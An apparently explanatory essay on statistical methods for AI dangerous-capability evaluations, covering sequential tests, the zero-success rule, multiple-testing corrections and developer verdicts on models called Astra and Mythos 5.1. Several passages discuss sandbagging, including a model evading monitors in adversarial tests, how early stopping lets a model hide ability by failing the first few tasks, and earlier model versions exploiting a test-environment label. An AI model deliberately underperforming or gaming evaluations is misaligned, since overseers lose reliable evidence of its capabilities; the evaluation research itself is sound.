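*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* tests whether a system's accuracy meets a threshold on its worst group of cases instead of on average. It uses two opposed null hypotheses (claims that a test tries to refute). The first is that no group making up at least 5% of cases has an accuracy below the threshold. The second is that the auditor's search will find such a group within a set budget of cases.

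To test the claim that no weak group exists, the auditor picks a group, draws a case from it and bets that the system will get it wrong. If the claim is true, no group offers a favourable bet, so the auditor can choose groups on a hunch and switch at any time. If the auditor's wealth reaches 20, the auditor concludes that a weak group exists.

If the auditor instead refutes the claim that the search will succeed, the system passes this audit. The auditor cannot reliably do this early. The researchers proved that, before the budgeted number of cases, any valid test's chance of refuting the claim when it is false is no higher than the error rate permitted when it is true. Passing is also weak evidence that the system has no weak group if the auditor searches badly. In the experiments, auditors with fixed sampling plans often passed systems that had one.

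The researchers simulated systems that were worse at the chemistry questions in a graduate-level science benchmark. An auditor who knew to look there needed only 15 to 25 cases to prove the weakness. The researchers also audited a system that extracts social information, such as housing problems, from clinical notes. It agreed with human readers 88% of the time overall, but between 58% and 100% depending on the category. With a threshold of 83%, the system would pass on average but fail in its worst categories. If an auditor tested only the 58% category and chose the best stake, the betting test would need about 17 cases on average.

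### When tasks are few and expensive

A decision with these guarantees can take far fewer items than the thousands *CELEUS* used to get a precise score. This matters for agent evaluations, where an evaluator may have 30 tasks at $300 each and critics could object that the guarantees require too many items. In the main simulations by Zhou and colleagues, deciding whether an update had changed a model's accuracy took 23 to 159 human labels when the old and new versions gave different answers to 15% of prompts. It took 128 to 1,535 when their answers differed on every prompt.

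With 30 tasks and one trial on each, an ordinary fixed-length 5% test declares a model above 50% if it solves at least 20. A bet with a 40% stake ends with a wealth of at least 20 if the model solves at least 22. A model at 80% passes the fixed test 97% of the time and the bet at least 87% of the time, but the bet usually finishes sooner, after about 18 tasks. At $300 per task, 18 tasks cost about $5,400, compared with $9,000 for all 30.

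For a model that solves 60% of tasks, 30 tasks are too few under either method. The fixed test detects that the model is above 50% only 29% of the time. Raising this to 95% takes about 265 tasks, while the bet takes about 150 on average. But the bet's length varies widely, and it would run past 265 tasks about 13% of the time.

A maximum length makes the bet stricter than necessary. *The Exact Ville Identity with Applications to E-Values* (2026) shows that the evaluator can then use a limit below 20 and still keep the 5% error rate. With the 20% stake, the chance of a false "above" verdict is at most a twentieth of the chance of detecting a 60% model within the maximum. If the chance of detection is 30%, the false "above" rate is at most 1.5%, so the evaluator can lower the limit somewhat and stay within 5%.

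Running each task several times does not make up for having only 30 tasks. With ten trials per task and a within-task correlation of 0.5, a bet on the share of successes needs about 85 tasks, or 850 trials, for a model with a 60% success rate. With one trial per task, it needs about 150 tasks and therefore 150 trials. With only 30 or 40 tasks, an evaluator can still make a weaker claim with the same guarantee, such as that the model solves more than 40% of tasks like these.

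## Concluding that a model lacks a capability

A developer that wants to release a model without extra safeguards may have to show that the model almost never succeeds at a dangerous task. The threshold is then very low, because even if a model completes an attack only once in a hundred attempts, someone who makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of at least one success. The evaluator therefore expects to see only failures and has to decide how many are enough to conclude that the model is below the threshold.

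### The zero-success rule

A model with success rate p fails n independent trials in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a rate of 1% at 95% confidence, the evaluator needs a run of failures that a 1% model would produce at most 5% of the time:

0.99ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln 0.99 = 298.1

The evaluator therefore needs 299 trials without a success. Ruling out 0.1% takes 2,995, about ten times as many.

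If a model fails all n attempts, the same equation gives 1 − 0.05^(1/n) as the highest success rate that the results do not rule out. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives this limit for medical studies in which no patient has a particular side effect. The limit is close to 3/n, an approximation that *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* calls the rule of three.

Tests of long agent tasks often have few trials. The UK AI Security Institute built a 32-step simulated attack on a corporate network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, in 3 of 10 attempts. If it had failed all ten, the evaluator could have ruled out only success rates above 26%. A "below" verdict also covers only the version tested. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026)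 reports that a second simulated attack remained unsolved until May 2026, when a newer version of the same model completed it in 3 of 10 attempts.

The zero-success rule also fails to clear many models below the threshold. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that a model with a 0.5% success rate, half the threshold, has only a 22% chance of completing the 299 trials without a success. For a model with a 0.1% success rate, the chance is 74%.

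An evaluator can allow for an occasional success by planning a longer test. Ruling out a 1% success rate takes 473 trials with at most one success, or 628 with at most two. But the evaluator must choose the plan in advance. An evaluator who plans 299 trials with no successes allowed, but extends the test to 473 after seeing one, will wrongly clear 7.6% of models with a 1% success rate. Restarting the count after each success is worse, because about 20% of these models produce a run of 299 failures within their first 598 trials.

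### Testing 1% against 0.1%

Wald's test allows for occasional successes without a plan fixed in advance. Suppose the low point is 0.1%, the high point is 1% and both permitted error rates are 5%. A success is ten times as probable at the high point, so it multiplies the likelihood ratio by 10. A failure is 99% probable at the high point and 99.9% probable at the low point, so it multiplies the ratio by 0.991. It therefore takes about 254 failures to offset one success.

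If the model fails every trial, the test reaches a "below" verdict after 326 trials. One success before then raises the number of failures needed to 580. Two successes within the first 185 trials are enough for an "above" verdict.

For a model with a 0.1% success rate, the sequential test takes about 415 trials on average. Wald's formula gives about 390 because it assumes that the test wrongly returns "above" 5% of the time, when the actual rate is 2.3%. The shortest fixed-length test that stays within the same permitted error rates takes 628 trials.

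| Test | Average trials, model at 0% | Model at 0.1% | Model at 1% | False "above" at 0.1% | False "below" at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-success rule, stopping at the first success | 299 | 259 | 95 | 25.9% | 5.0% |
| Wald's test | 326 | 415 | 250 | 2.3% | 5.1% |
| Fixed test, at most two successes | 628 | 628 | 628 | 2.6% | 5.0% |

At a true rate of 0.1%, Wald's test saves about a third of the fixed test's trials, compared with about half in the 40%–60% example after matching the actual error rates. Early stopping helps less here because each failure adds little evidence. Even a model that fails every trial, the worst possible result, needs 326 trials, whereas a model far below the gap in the 40%–60% test finished after about 13 items. Early stopping saves much more on models that have the capability. A model with a 10% success rate gets its second success after about 20 trials,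 which is usually enough for a verdict.

Grading errors are more serious because a single success carries so much weight. If a grader wrongly accepts 1% of failed attempts, a model that never succeeds will appear to succeed 1% of the time and will usually get an "above" verdict. A specialist can correct this quickly by checking the few attempts that the grader accepted. Missed successes are harder to correct because they could be anywhere among hundreds of recorded failures. If the grader misses half of all successes, the evaluator needs 598 recorded failures to rule out a true success rate of 1%.

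*When Can We Conclude a Dangerous Capability is Absent?* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, International Conference on Machine Learning, 2026) presents one-sided tests for concluding that a model's true success rate is below a safety threshold, given the number of successes in a set of independent trials. It derives exact tests for a fixed number of trials and a sequential version based on Wald's test. The sequential version needs up to 40% fewer trials on average when the capability is absent.

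In a reanalysis of published evaluation data, several widely cited negative findings turned out to be statistically underpowered for the thresholds implied by the accompanying policy claims. If a model fails all 50 of 50 trials, the result rules out only success rates above 5.8% at 95% confidence, so it cannot support a claim that the rate is below 1%.

### Extra caution near zero

Precision-based stopping can end a test too soon when successes are rare, because the interval narrows quickly when nearly all results are failures. With a uniform prior and no successes, a 97% credible interval is less than 5 percentage points wide after 68 failures. A model with a 1% success rate would fail 68 times in a row about half the time.

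Optstop guards against this by widening the interval fivefold when the estimated rate is below 1%, so the original interval must be less than 1 percentage point wide before testing stops. With the same uniform prior and no successes, that takes 348 failures, slightly more than a test designed to rule out a 1% success rate needs. Optstop uses a different prior, so its stopping points differ.

In *Knowing When to Stop*, Pilditch tested this safeguard on 2,000 simulated trials with an intended success rate of 1% and an actual rate of 0.65%. Without the multiplier, optstop stopped after 120 trials and estimated a rate of 2.7%. With a multiplier of five, it stopped after 910 trials and estimated 0.8%. With multipliers of 10 and 50, it used 1,590 to 1,920 trials, and the estimate was only slightly more accurate.

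The early estimate of 2.7% was too high, which is the safer error when a capability is dangerous. But if the success rate is 0.65%, 120 independent trials will produce no successes 46% of the time, and an evaluator could then wrongly conclude that the model is harmless.

The experiment also applied the safeguard to estimated rates below 10%, whereas the package's default is 1%, so an estimate of 2.7% after 120 trials might not have triggered the default safeguard. For a cut at 0.1%, an interval 1 percentage point wide is much too wide. An evaluator with a definite cut should use it to calculate the number of failures needed.

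### Five capabilities at once

Suppose a developer tests a model for five dangerous capabilities, using 299 trials and the zero-success rule for each. If the model's success rate is 1% on all five and the results are independent, the chance of at least one false "below" verdict is 22%.

Bukkapatnam and Karuturi derive two corrections for testing several capabilities. One, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. With five tests, the permitted false "below" rate is 1% per test, so each test requires 459 failures instead of 299. The total rises from 1,495 trials to 2,295.

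The Simes correction is less strict than the Bonferroni correction when all the results are similar. It uses each test's p-value, which here is the chance that a model with a 1% success rate would fail every trial. The evaluator ranks the five p-values and rejects the hypothesis that the model has all five capabilities if at least one p-value is at or below its threshold, which is 1% for the smallest, 2% for the second smallest, and so on up to 5% for the largest. After 299 failures on each capability, all five p-values are 4.95%. With the Bonferroni correction, the evaluator could not rule out any of the capabilities. With the Simes correction, the evaluator could conclude that the model lacks at least one, but not which.

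The developer needs no correction if it will release the model only when all five verdicts are "below", so 299 trials each are enough. To be released, a model that has even one of the capabilities at 1% must get a "below" verdict on it by luck, which happens at most 5% of the time. The developer does need the correction when each verdict has its own consequence, for example when it removes one safeguard for each capability it rules out.

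*Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) warns that strict corrections such as Bonferroni can hide real risks. The warning concerns studies that start from the assumption that a model gives no dangerous help and look for evidence that it does, where correction makes danger harder to detect. It doesn't conflict with Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, who ask for evidence that a capability is absent, because the same correction then makes a model harder to clear. The paper also recommends that researchers who find no significant effect test whether the effect lies within limits set in advance, because a small study can easily miss a real effect.

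Testing more capabilities also produces more false alarms. If a model's true rate is 0.1% on all five capabilities, the zero-success rule fails to clear at least one of them 78% of the time, compared with 11% for Wald's test. A developer that expects to test many capabilities therefore has a stronger reason to use the longer test.

Five separate tests cannot find a problem that nobody thought to test for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) proposes running the system on typical tasks until the chance that the next run shows a new kind of failure falls below a set limit. A classic estimate of this chance is the share of runs that showed a kind of failure seen in no other run. If six of 300 runs did, the estimate is 2%. The paper constructs an upper bound on this chance that stays valid whenever the developer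 stops testing. On records of real coding agents, this bound was tighter than one based on the classic estimate and corrected for repeated checks. But the method covers only failures that typical tasks can bring out, so it could miss a dangerous capability that ordinary users never ask for.

### Rates too low to test

Kaur, of APIsec Research Labs, a security company's research arm, calculates how much evidence a clean result provides in tests that try to provoke harmful output, where each harmful output counts as a success. Kaur compares a worrying success rate with an acceptable rate half as high, using a benchmark of 520 prompts.

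| Worrying rate | No successes in 520 trials | One success in 520 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 13.7 to 1 for the acceptable rate | 6.8 to 1 for the acceptable rate |
| 0.5% | 3.7 to 1 for the acceptable rate | 1.8 to 1 for the acceptable rate |
| 0.1% | 1.3 to 1 for the acceptable rate | 1.5 to 1 for the worrying rate |
| 0.01% | 1.03 to 1 for the acceptable rate | 1.9 to 1 for the worrying rate |

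A clean result and a single success carry equal weight as evidence when the worrying rate is about 0.13%. Above that rate, the clean result is stronger evidence, and Kaur uses this to argue against dismissing safety benchmarks as worthless. The two results support opposite conclusions only up to a worrying rate of about 0.27%. Above that, a single success also favours the acceptable rate, because a model at the worrying rate would probably have produced more successes. If the question is whether the model can produce the output at all, Kaur notes that a reproduced success is strong evidence that it can, while a clean result is almost no evidence that it can't.

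Kaur also calculates the lowest worrying rate at which an affordable benchmark can show that a model is safe. If an evaluator can run at most 100,000 independent trials and wants a clean result to at least halve the odds that the model is at the worrying rate, this limit is about 0.0014%. If the result must reduce the odds a hundredfold, as in Kaur's example of the loss-ratio rule, the limit rises to about 0.009%.

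| Rate | Failures needed to rule it out at 95% confidence | Failures needed for a hundredfold shift towards half the rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 915 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 9,204 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 92,097 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 921,028 |

A budget of 100,000 trials is realistic for short prompts that a program can grade, but rarely for agents. At $10 per run, 299 trials cost about $3,000 and 2,995 cost about $30,000. At $300 per run, the costs are about $90,000 and $900,000. If the trials are dependent, more are needed and the total costs are higher.

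Kaur compared eight public test suites with these requirements. Seven had at least 299 prompts, but the largest had 2,100, too few to rule out a 0.1% rate of harmful output. A model with that rate would produce no harmful output on a 520-prompt suite 59% of the time. Kaur does not claim that the rate for any particular catastrophic harm is below the limit.

### Better tasks instead of more trials

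One reply to these numbers, which Kaur supports, is to use tasks that separate capable models from incapable ones more sharply. Suppose a team of experts can elicit the harmful behaviour in 90% of campaigns against a dangerous model and 10% of campaigns against an acceptable one. A failed campaign is then nine times as likely if the model is acceptable as if it is dangerous. If the rates were instead 0.1% and 0.05% per benchmark prompt, the same evidence would require about 4,400 prompts with no harmful behaviour.

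Kaur's argument depends on two illustrative percentages. If the experts also succeed in 85% of campaigns against acceptable models, five failed campaigns provide less evidence than one did before. To estimate the first percentage, the evaluator needs to test a reference model known to have the capability, and Kaur finds that developers almost never report doing this. A campaign of a hundred prompts, each based on the previous answer, counts as one trial. A security company may benefit from the conclusion that skilled attacks are worth more than benchmarks, but readers can easily check the arithmetic.

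The best tasks for a "below" verdict are ones that a dangerous model would usually solve and an acceptable model would usually fail. As the item response calculations showed, making tasks harder does not by itself make a failure more informative.

Another approach is to divide a long task into milestones and start the agent from a prepared state before each one. Phuong and colleagues (2024) did this for a task with four milestones. Two Gemini models failed all ten unguided attempts at every milestone. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed these results at 97.5% confidence.

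Forty failures on the whole task would rule out success rates above 8.8%. Forty failures spread over four milestones can rule out much lower rates, because the agent has to pass all four to complete the task. If its chance at each milestone were 8.8%, it would fail all 40 attempts 2.5% of the time, and its chance of completing the task without a failure would be 0.088⁴, or about 1 in 16,600. This is the highest completion rate at which the 40 failures would be at least 2.5% likely, even if the agent's chances differ between milestones. Ruling out higher rates by testing the whole task directly would take about 61,000 failures.

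This calculation is valid only if the chance of passing each milestone stays within its limit whatever happened earlier in the run. Suppose the agent's initial plan determines which milestones it passes, and 8.8% of plans work at all four while the rest work at none. The agent would pass each milestone 8.8% of the time in separate tests, but it would also complete the whole task 8.8% of the time, more than a thousand times the calculated limit. The agent might also find a route that avoids a milestone, or reach it in a better position than the prepared state provides. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues cite earlier work which found that milestone estimates can understate success on the whole task.

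The limit for repeated attempts also depends on whether the agent keeps its progress after a failure. If each failure sends it back to the start, the 40 failures support the claim that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task within 185 milestone attempts. If it keeps its progress, they support that claim for only 10 attempts.

Milestones can also show how close a failing model came. Two models can both have zero successes even if one usually stops at the second step and the other usually stops at the last. The UK AI Security Institute advises placing less confidence in an argument from inability as results approach the danger threshold.

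An evaluator with access to a model's internals can use fewer trials to estimate how often the model produces a rare output by making that output more common. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activity to create an unsafe version, sample answers from it, and weight each answer by how much less likely the original model is to give it. For example, if 250 of 500 answers are harmful and each of those is 5,000 times as likely from the unsafe version, the estimated rate for the original is 1 in 10,000. In their experiments, this method needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling.

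The model Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when only its most likely answer to each was counted. When Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests.

This method suits cases in which a model has the knowledge but usually refuses to use it. If the model fails because the task is too difficult, a version altered to refuse less often may also produce no successes to weight. The estimate is then zero, and the evaluator cannot tell whether the model lacks the capability or the alteration failed to elicit it.

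## From a test verdict to a claim about capability

A sequential test classifies a model's success rate on one pool of items, under the conditions of the test. Safety policies ask what the model could do for someone determined to misuse it. To get from the verdict to an answer, an evaluator needs four premises:

- The model is above (or below) the cut on this pool.
- The pool represents the capability.
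- The observed performance is the best the model can give.
- The cut marks the level that matters.

Alpha and beta limit errors only in the first premise. Suppose poor prompting or a poor choice of tasks has a 10% chance of hiding a capability, and a capable model always gets a "below" verdict when this happens. With beta at 5%, the evaluator misses a capable model 14.5% of the time. Cutting beta to 0.1% reduces this only to 10.1%, and in the 40%–60% example it more than doubles the length of the test for a model at 40%.

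### Elicitation and underperformance

*Elicitation* is the prompting, tools, training and attempts that an evaluator uses to bring out a model's best performance. Luck aside, a model cannot show an ability it lacks, so if its success rate in the test is above the cut, its best possible rate is too. If its success rate is below the cut, its best possible rate may still be above it, because weak elicitation can hide ability. For example, if a model could solve 60% of tasks but refuses a third of them, its success rate in the test is 40%, and Wald's test between 40% and 60% returns "below" 96% of the time. Stricter error rates would make that verdict more likely.

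Refusals can lower a model's score enough to change the verdict. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's September model scored 48.4% on 156 questions about errors in laboratory procedures, and 63.5% after an adjustment for refusals. A threshold of 55% would fall between the two scores. The number of attempts also matters. On ten long cyberattack scenarios from the security company Irregular, GPT-6 Astra solved nine at least once but succeeded in only 59% of attempts on average.

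Developers often test a "helpful-only" version of a model, which has no safeguards, but this version does not always perform best. When OpenAI tested how well Astra could predict the effects of mutations on a protein, the helpful-only version scored 0.35 and the ordinary one 0.40. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, the helpful-only version still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of biology tasks, though Anthropic believes this did not significantly affect its conclusions.

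A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could do this undetected in adversarial tests, where OpenAI pushed the model to evade its monitors. This result doesn't show that Astra sandbags without prompting.

Early stopping makes sandbagging easier to hide. A model that could solve every task has to fail only the first eight to get a "below" verdict from Wald's test. In the equivalent fixed test of 65 tasks, it has to fail at least 33. If a monitor has an independent 10% chance of noticing each deliberate failure, it will notice at least one in 57% of the sequential tests and 97% of the fixed ones. An evaluator who suspects sandbagging should therefore set a minimum number of tasks.

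A success is evidence of a capability only if the model solved the intended problem. ExploitBench is a set of 41 tasks in which a model has to turn a known flaw in a browser's JavaScript engine into a working attack. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the intended flaw, so it used a different published flaw that it recalled. The automatic grader gave Astra credit for the harder problem of exploiting the intended flaw, although Astra had only shown that it could reuse a known attack.

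### From a pool to a capability

In *Certifying Capabilities from Finite Tests*, Wu, Sima and Szpankowski (2026) define a capability over a whole family of tasks and ask when a limited number of queries can establish it. The answer depends on whether the claim is about an average or a rule.

A claim about average performance is harder to support when users may deploy a model in several environments, each with its own mix of tasks. If ten environments have no tasks in common, the evaluator has to test each one separately, which takes about ten times as many trials as testing one. If the environments overlap, the evaluator can use one sample for all of them.

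Suppose there are two types of task, and the share of the first type ranges from 20% to 80% across environments. The evaluator draws half the sample from each type and then reweights the results. For the environment with 80% of the first type, each result of that type counts 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 times, and each result of the other type counts 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 times. Uneven weights make the estimate noisier, so the evaluator needs more trials. The increase is roughly the average squared weight:

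0.5 × 1.6² + 0.5 × 0.4² = 1.36

About 1.36 times as many trials are therefore enough for any mix in that range. Wu and colleagues prove that the total number of trials grows in proportion to this factor, and otherwise only with the logarithm of the number of environments. If ten environments have no tasks in common, the factor is 10. The theorem assumes that the evaluator knows every environment in advance, but nobody has a complete list of the systems that cyberattackers might target.

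Rule-like claims, such as the claim that a model always adds correctly, are much harder to establish. Suppose the task is to add two numbers of up to about a million, which gives about 1.1 trillion possible inputs. One model is always right, while another is wrong only on a block of 2,001 inputs whose location the evaluator doesn't know. An evaluator who makes 137 million queries has at most a 25% chance of querying an input in the block, and otherwise sees identical answers from both models. The faulty model can be simple, because a short program can check whether an input lies in the block.

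This hardly matters for an average, since 2,001 errors in a trillion is about two in a billion, but it does matter for any claim that contains "never". The same argument applies to successes, so no feasible number of failed attempts can show that a model has no small group of dangerous tasks on which it succeeds.

An evaluator can do better by knowing how errors are distributed across inputs. Wu and colleagues give the example of parity functions, which check whether a chosen set of bits contains an odd number of ones. Any two different parity functions disagree on exactly half of all inputs, so a wrong one answers ten random queries correctly only about once in a thousand tests. Wu and colleagues expect that neural networks in general lack this structure. They recommend that evaluators state the assumptions behind a guarantee. They also recommend treating evaluation as a sequential decision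 in which the evaluator chooses queries to probe the capability, whereas Wald's test covers only when to stop.

### OpenAI's verdict on Astra

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on dangerous capabilities, has a Critical level for cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if it can either find and exploit previously unknown flaws of all severity levels in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal.

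OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra, which was then unreleased. It tightened security, extended monitoring to every use of Astra as an agent, and paused internal work that did not yet meet the new requirements. In effect, OpenAI treated an undecided result as "above" while it continued testing.

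OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) gave the firm verdict on 1 September. Astra had a perfect score on ExploitBench. On a newer version with 20 recently disclosed flaws, it did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two flaws that nobody had known about. OpenAI's experts also had Astra attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system, and supervised it without offering ideas. Astra took 29 hours to build a working attack on a copy of the browser that lacked some of the public release's protections, and another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public release. The attack on the operating system took 12 hours.

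OpenAI concluded from this evidence, taken "all together", that Astra was above the threshold. The threshold does not quantify "many" or "hardened", and OpenAI gave no error rate or stopping rule for the verdict.

A sequential test would have added little to the finding that Astra can attack a hardened system, because one genuine success establishes that. It could have helped show whether Astra can attack "many" of them. Suppose OpenAI had listed suitable targets and defined "many" as more than half of them. With the gap from 40% to 60%, an "above" verdict would take at least eight successful attacks. At 41 hours each, eight attacks run one after another would take two weeks. A model that succeeds 60% of the time would need 37 attempts on average, which would take two months. Running them in parallel would save time but require more expert supervisors. The verdict would probably have been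 the same, but outsiders could have checked how OpenAI got from two targets to "many".

In Irregular's tests, by contrast, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware but none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets. Seven failures rule out only success rates above 35%. They also do not invalidate Astra's two successes in OpenAI's tests, where it could use up to 64 subagents and had many hours to work.

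OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (November 2026) separates the evaluations OpenAI uses to assess its thresholds from "additional informational assessments". This lets readers see which results count towards the thresholds. It also prevents a developer from picking convenient tests, but only if the developer separates them before seeing the results.

### Anthropic's verdict on Mythos 5.1

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has a threshold, called CB-2, for novel chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if it can substitute for the scarce experts a well-resourced team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic concluded in September that Mythos 5.1 was below this threshold.

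The automated tests had numerical benchmarks for what Anthropic calls "notable capability", and Mythos 5.1 passed most of them. The first three tests in the table concern CB-1, an easier threshold that covers known weapons, and the other two concern CB-2.

| Test | Benchmark | Mythos 5.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Two long virology tasks | Above 0.80 on each | 0.81 and 0.87 |
| Virology questions with images | Expert average of 0.221 | 0.58 |
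| Evading DNA-order screening | All criteria met for all 10 pathogens | Met for 1 of 10 |
| Modelling and designing RNA sequences | Better than 75% of 57 skilled people | Passed |
| Predicting whether virus shells assemble | Better than a standard protein model | Passed |

Anthropic describes the two CB-2 tests as early indicators of skills that are necessary but not sufficient. A model that lacks a necessary skill is below the threshold, but having the skill does not put a model above it. Tests of component skills can therefore support only a "below" verdict, and weak elicitation undermines that verdict.

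Mythos 5.1's performance on the RNA test depended on elicitation. The model made eight attempts, each with two hours of tool use and a million tokens. When Anthropic instead allowed 24 hours and two million tokens, and gave it graded reports on an earlier model's attempts, Mythos 5.1 improved on every measure.

Since Mythos 5.1 had passed both CB-2 tests, the verdict depended on expert judgement. Reviewers rated the model's help from 0 to 4, where 4 means help comparable to a world-leading expert's. The biologists' median rating was 2. Two chemists compared the model to a knowledgeable expert, while another gave it 0. Anthropic also cited the model's lack of new ideas, poor strategic judgement, and mistakes that only a specialist would catch.

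These are relevant weaknesses, but the samples were small. If each chemist counts as one trial, three ratings below 4 rule out only that more than 63% of such chemists would give a 4. Anthropic also reports an exercise in which five teams, two of them with specialists in plant disease, used the model to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. The graders could not reliably tell which teams had specialists, and the best team without one outscored one of the specialist teams. But the exercise was too small to show a specialist advantage at the 5% level, because the specialist teams would take the top two places by chance one time in ten.

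Anthropic gave no numerical cutoff, error rate or stopping rule for CB-2. It could have used a sequential test to decide when to stop recruiting reviewers. With the 40%–60% gap and 5% error rates, at least eight reviewers would have had to agree before it could stop. But Anthropic still would not have known how reviewers would rate a model that really was above CB-2, because it had no such model for comparison.

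The verdict had less effect than it would under a strict threshold, because Anthropic kept the expanded biology safeguards it had introduced for Mythos 5. Its policy also allows it to spend less time on whether a model has crossed a threshold if the necessary safeguards are already in place. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) describes the same arrangement for the next version. The public gets a model with strong biology and cybersecurity safeguards, and organisations must apply for the less restricted one.

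Developers can change their thresholds, so "below" verdicts on two successive models may not mean the same thing. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists updated thresholds for novel weapons and for automated AI research.

For AI research, Anthropic uses a numerical threshold, which is a sustained doubling in the pace of AI progress that it can attribute to AI. No pool of test items measures that pace directly, so Wald's test does not apply without modification.

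### What a saturated test still shows

A test is *saturated* when the models of interest solve nearly every item. The UK AI Security Institute's hardest simulated network is nearly saturated. According to the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the designers planted no route for an attacker. GPT-6.2 Astra nevertheless succeeded in all 12 runs, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 before an infrastructure fault stopped the last one, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

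Twelve successes rule out success rates below 78% at 95% confidence, and eleven rule out rates below 76%. Both models are therefore well above a 50% threshold, but the test cannot show which is better. Wald's test between 40% and 60% would have stopped after eight runs. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) puts the computing cost of the quickest run at about $50, so stopping early would have saved $200 at that price.

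The doubts about this result concern the other premises. Thesis9 points out that no security team was watching the network and that a setup error gave the model a head start. A sequential test would still have counted every run as an ordinary success. The institute also switched off the model's cyber safeguards. This is the right choice for measuring ability, but it means the result does not show what a member of the public could do with the released version.

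A perfect score can also depend on how the evaluator counts successes. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, and noze's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 39.0% on the version with recent flaws. Memorised attacks may explain part of the difference. But ExploitBench gives full credit if any of five attempts succeeds, whereas OpenAI describes the newer results as rates of successful code execution. If 39% is the success rate for single attempts, a model with that chance on every task would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts.

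Saturation does not by itself weaken an "above" verdict, because a score at the ceiling is above any cut set below it. If harmless models also reach the ceiling, though, the cut was too low. In a test of running online influence campaigns, the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 scored in the range that Anthropic associates with one of its thresholds. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test appeared saturated and used simulated people. The simulated people are the better reason for doubt, since a model that persuades them may not persuade real ones.

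Saturated tests remain useful for weaker models. Anthropic did not run its older AI research tests on Mythos 5.1, because recent models had already beaten the best human results on many of them. A smaller model might still fail those tests, which would be evidence that it lacks the more advanced capability.

### Fixed thresholds or combined judgement

The case for numerical thresholds is that a developer can commit to them before it knows the results. This matters because a company that wants to release a model has a reason to interpret unclear evidence favourably. If the rule is "above 60% on this pool, with these error rates", outsiders can check whether the company followed it. With CB-2, nobody outside Anthropic could have said in advance which results would change the verdict.

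The case against fixed rules is that a score can be wrong in ways only a person would notice. OpenAI used to set a threshold of 30% on a test of predicting which proteins bind to a target. Astra scored 0%, which would have been reassuring under a fixed rule. But when OpenAI read the transcripts, it found that some earlier versions of the model had used a label in the test environment to work out how many correct answers there were, and it retired the test.

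The thresholds can also be hard to justify. OpenAI now has four tests for the Critical level in biology, and Astra fell short of the "indicative threshold" on all of them. OpenAI based three of these thresholds partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, and acknowledged for each one that the number was difficult to choose. A sequential test could classify a model against such a threshold very reliably, but the result would still be only as meaningful as the experts' estimates.

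An evaluator who combines several kinds of evidence may still be able to state error rates. In principle, they could calculate one likelihood ratio from all the results and then apply the loss-ratio rule. This requires reference models already known to be above or below the threshold. In cybersecurity, OpenAI now has GPT-6 Astra, which it judged to be Critical, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which it did not. Anthropic had no comparable pair for CB-2, so it had to rely more on judgement.

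### A screen before a fuller assessment

A developer can combine both approaches by using the sequential test only to decide which models need a full assessment and having experts judge what that assessment shows. Some developers already run part of a benchmark before deciding whether to run the rest. OpenAI's August announcement similarly triggered precautions before the final verdict.

Irregular's 226 challenges show how such a screen might work. Astra solved 38% of them and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 15%, so an evaluator could use those rates as the high and low points. False alarms do little harm here, so the evaluator can again use an alpha of 20% and a beta of 0.1%. If the evaluator draws challenges at random, Wald's formula predicts that the test would take an average of about 10 challenges for a model as strong as Astra and 39 for one like Sol. The true averages would be slightly higher.

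Suppose a developer screens 100 model versions, of which 10 are as strong as Astra and 90 are like Sol. At most about 28 would go on to a full assessment, instead of all 100, and the chance of missing any of the 10 would be about 1%.

This calculation assumes that the strong versions perform as well as they can. If one of them refused 40% of the challenges, its success rate would fall from 38% to 23%, and the screen would miss it more than a third of the time instead of once in a thousand. Lowering the high point to 23% would allow for this, but a model like Sol would then need about 250 challenges on average, more than Irregular's whole set. It would usually take less effort to reduce the refusals before the screen begins.
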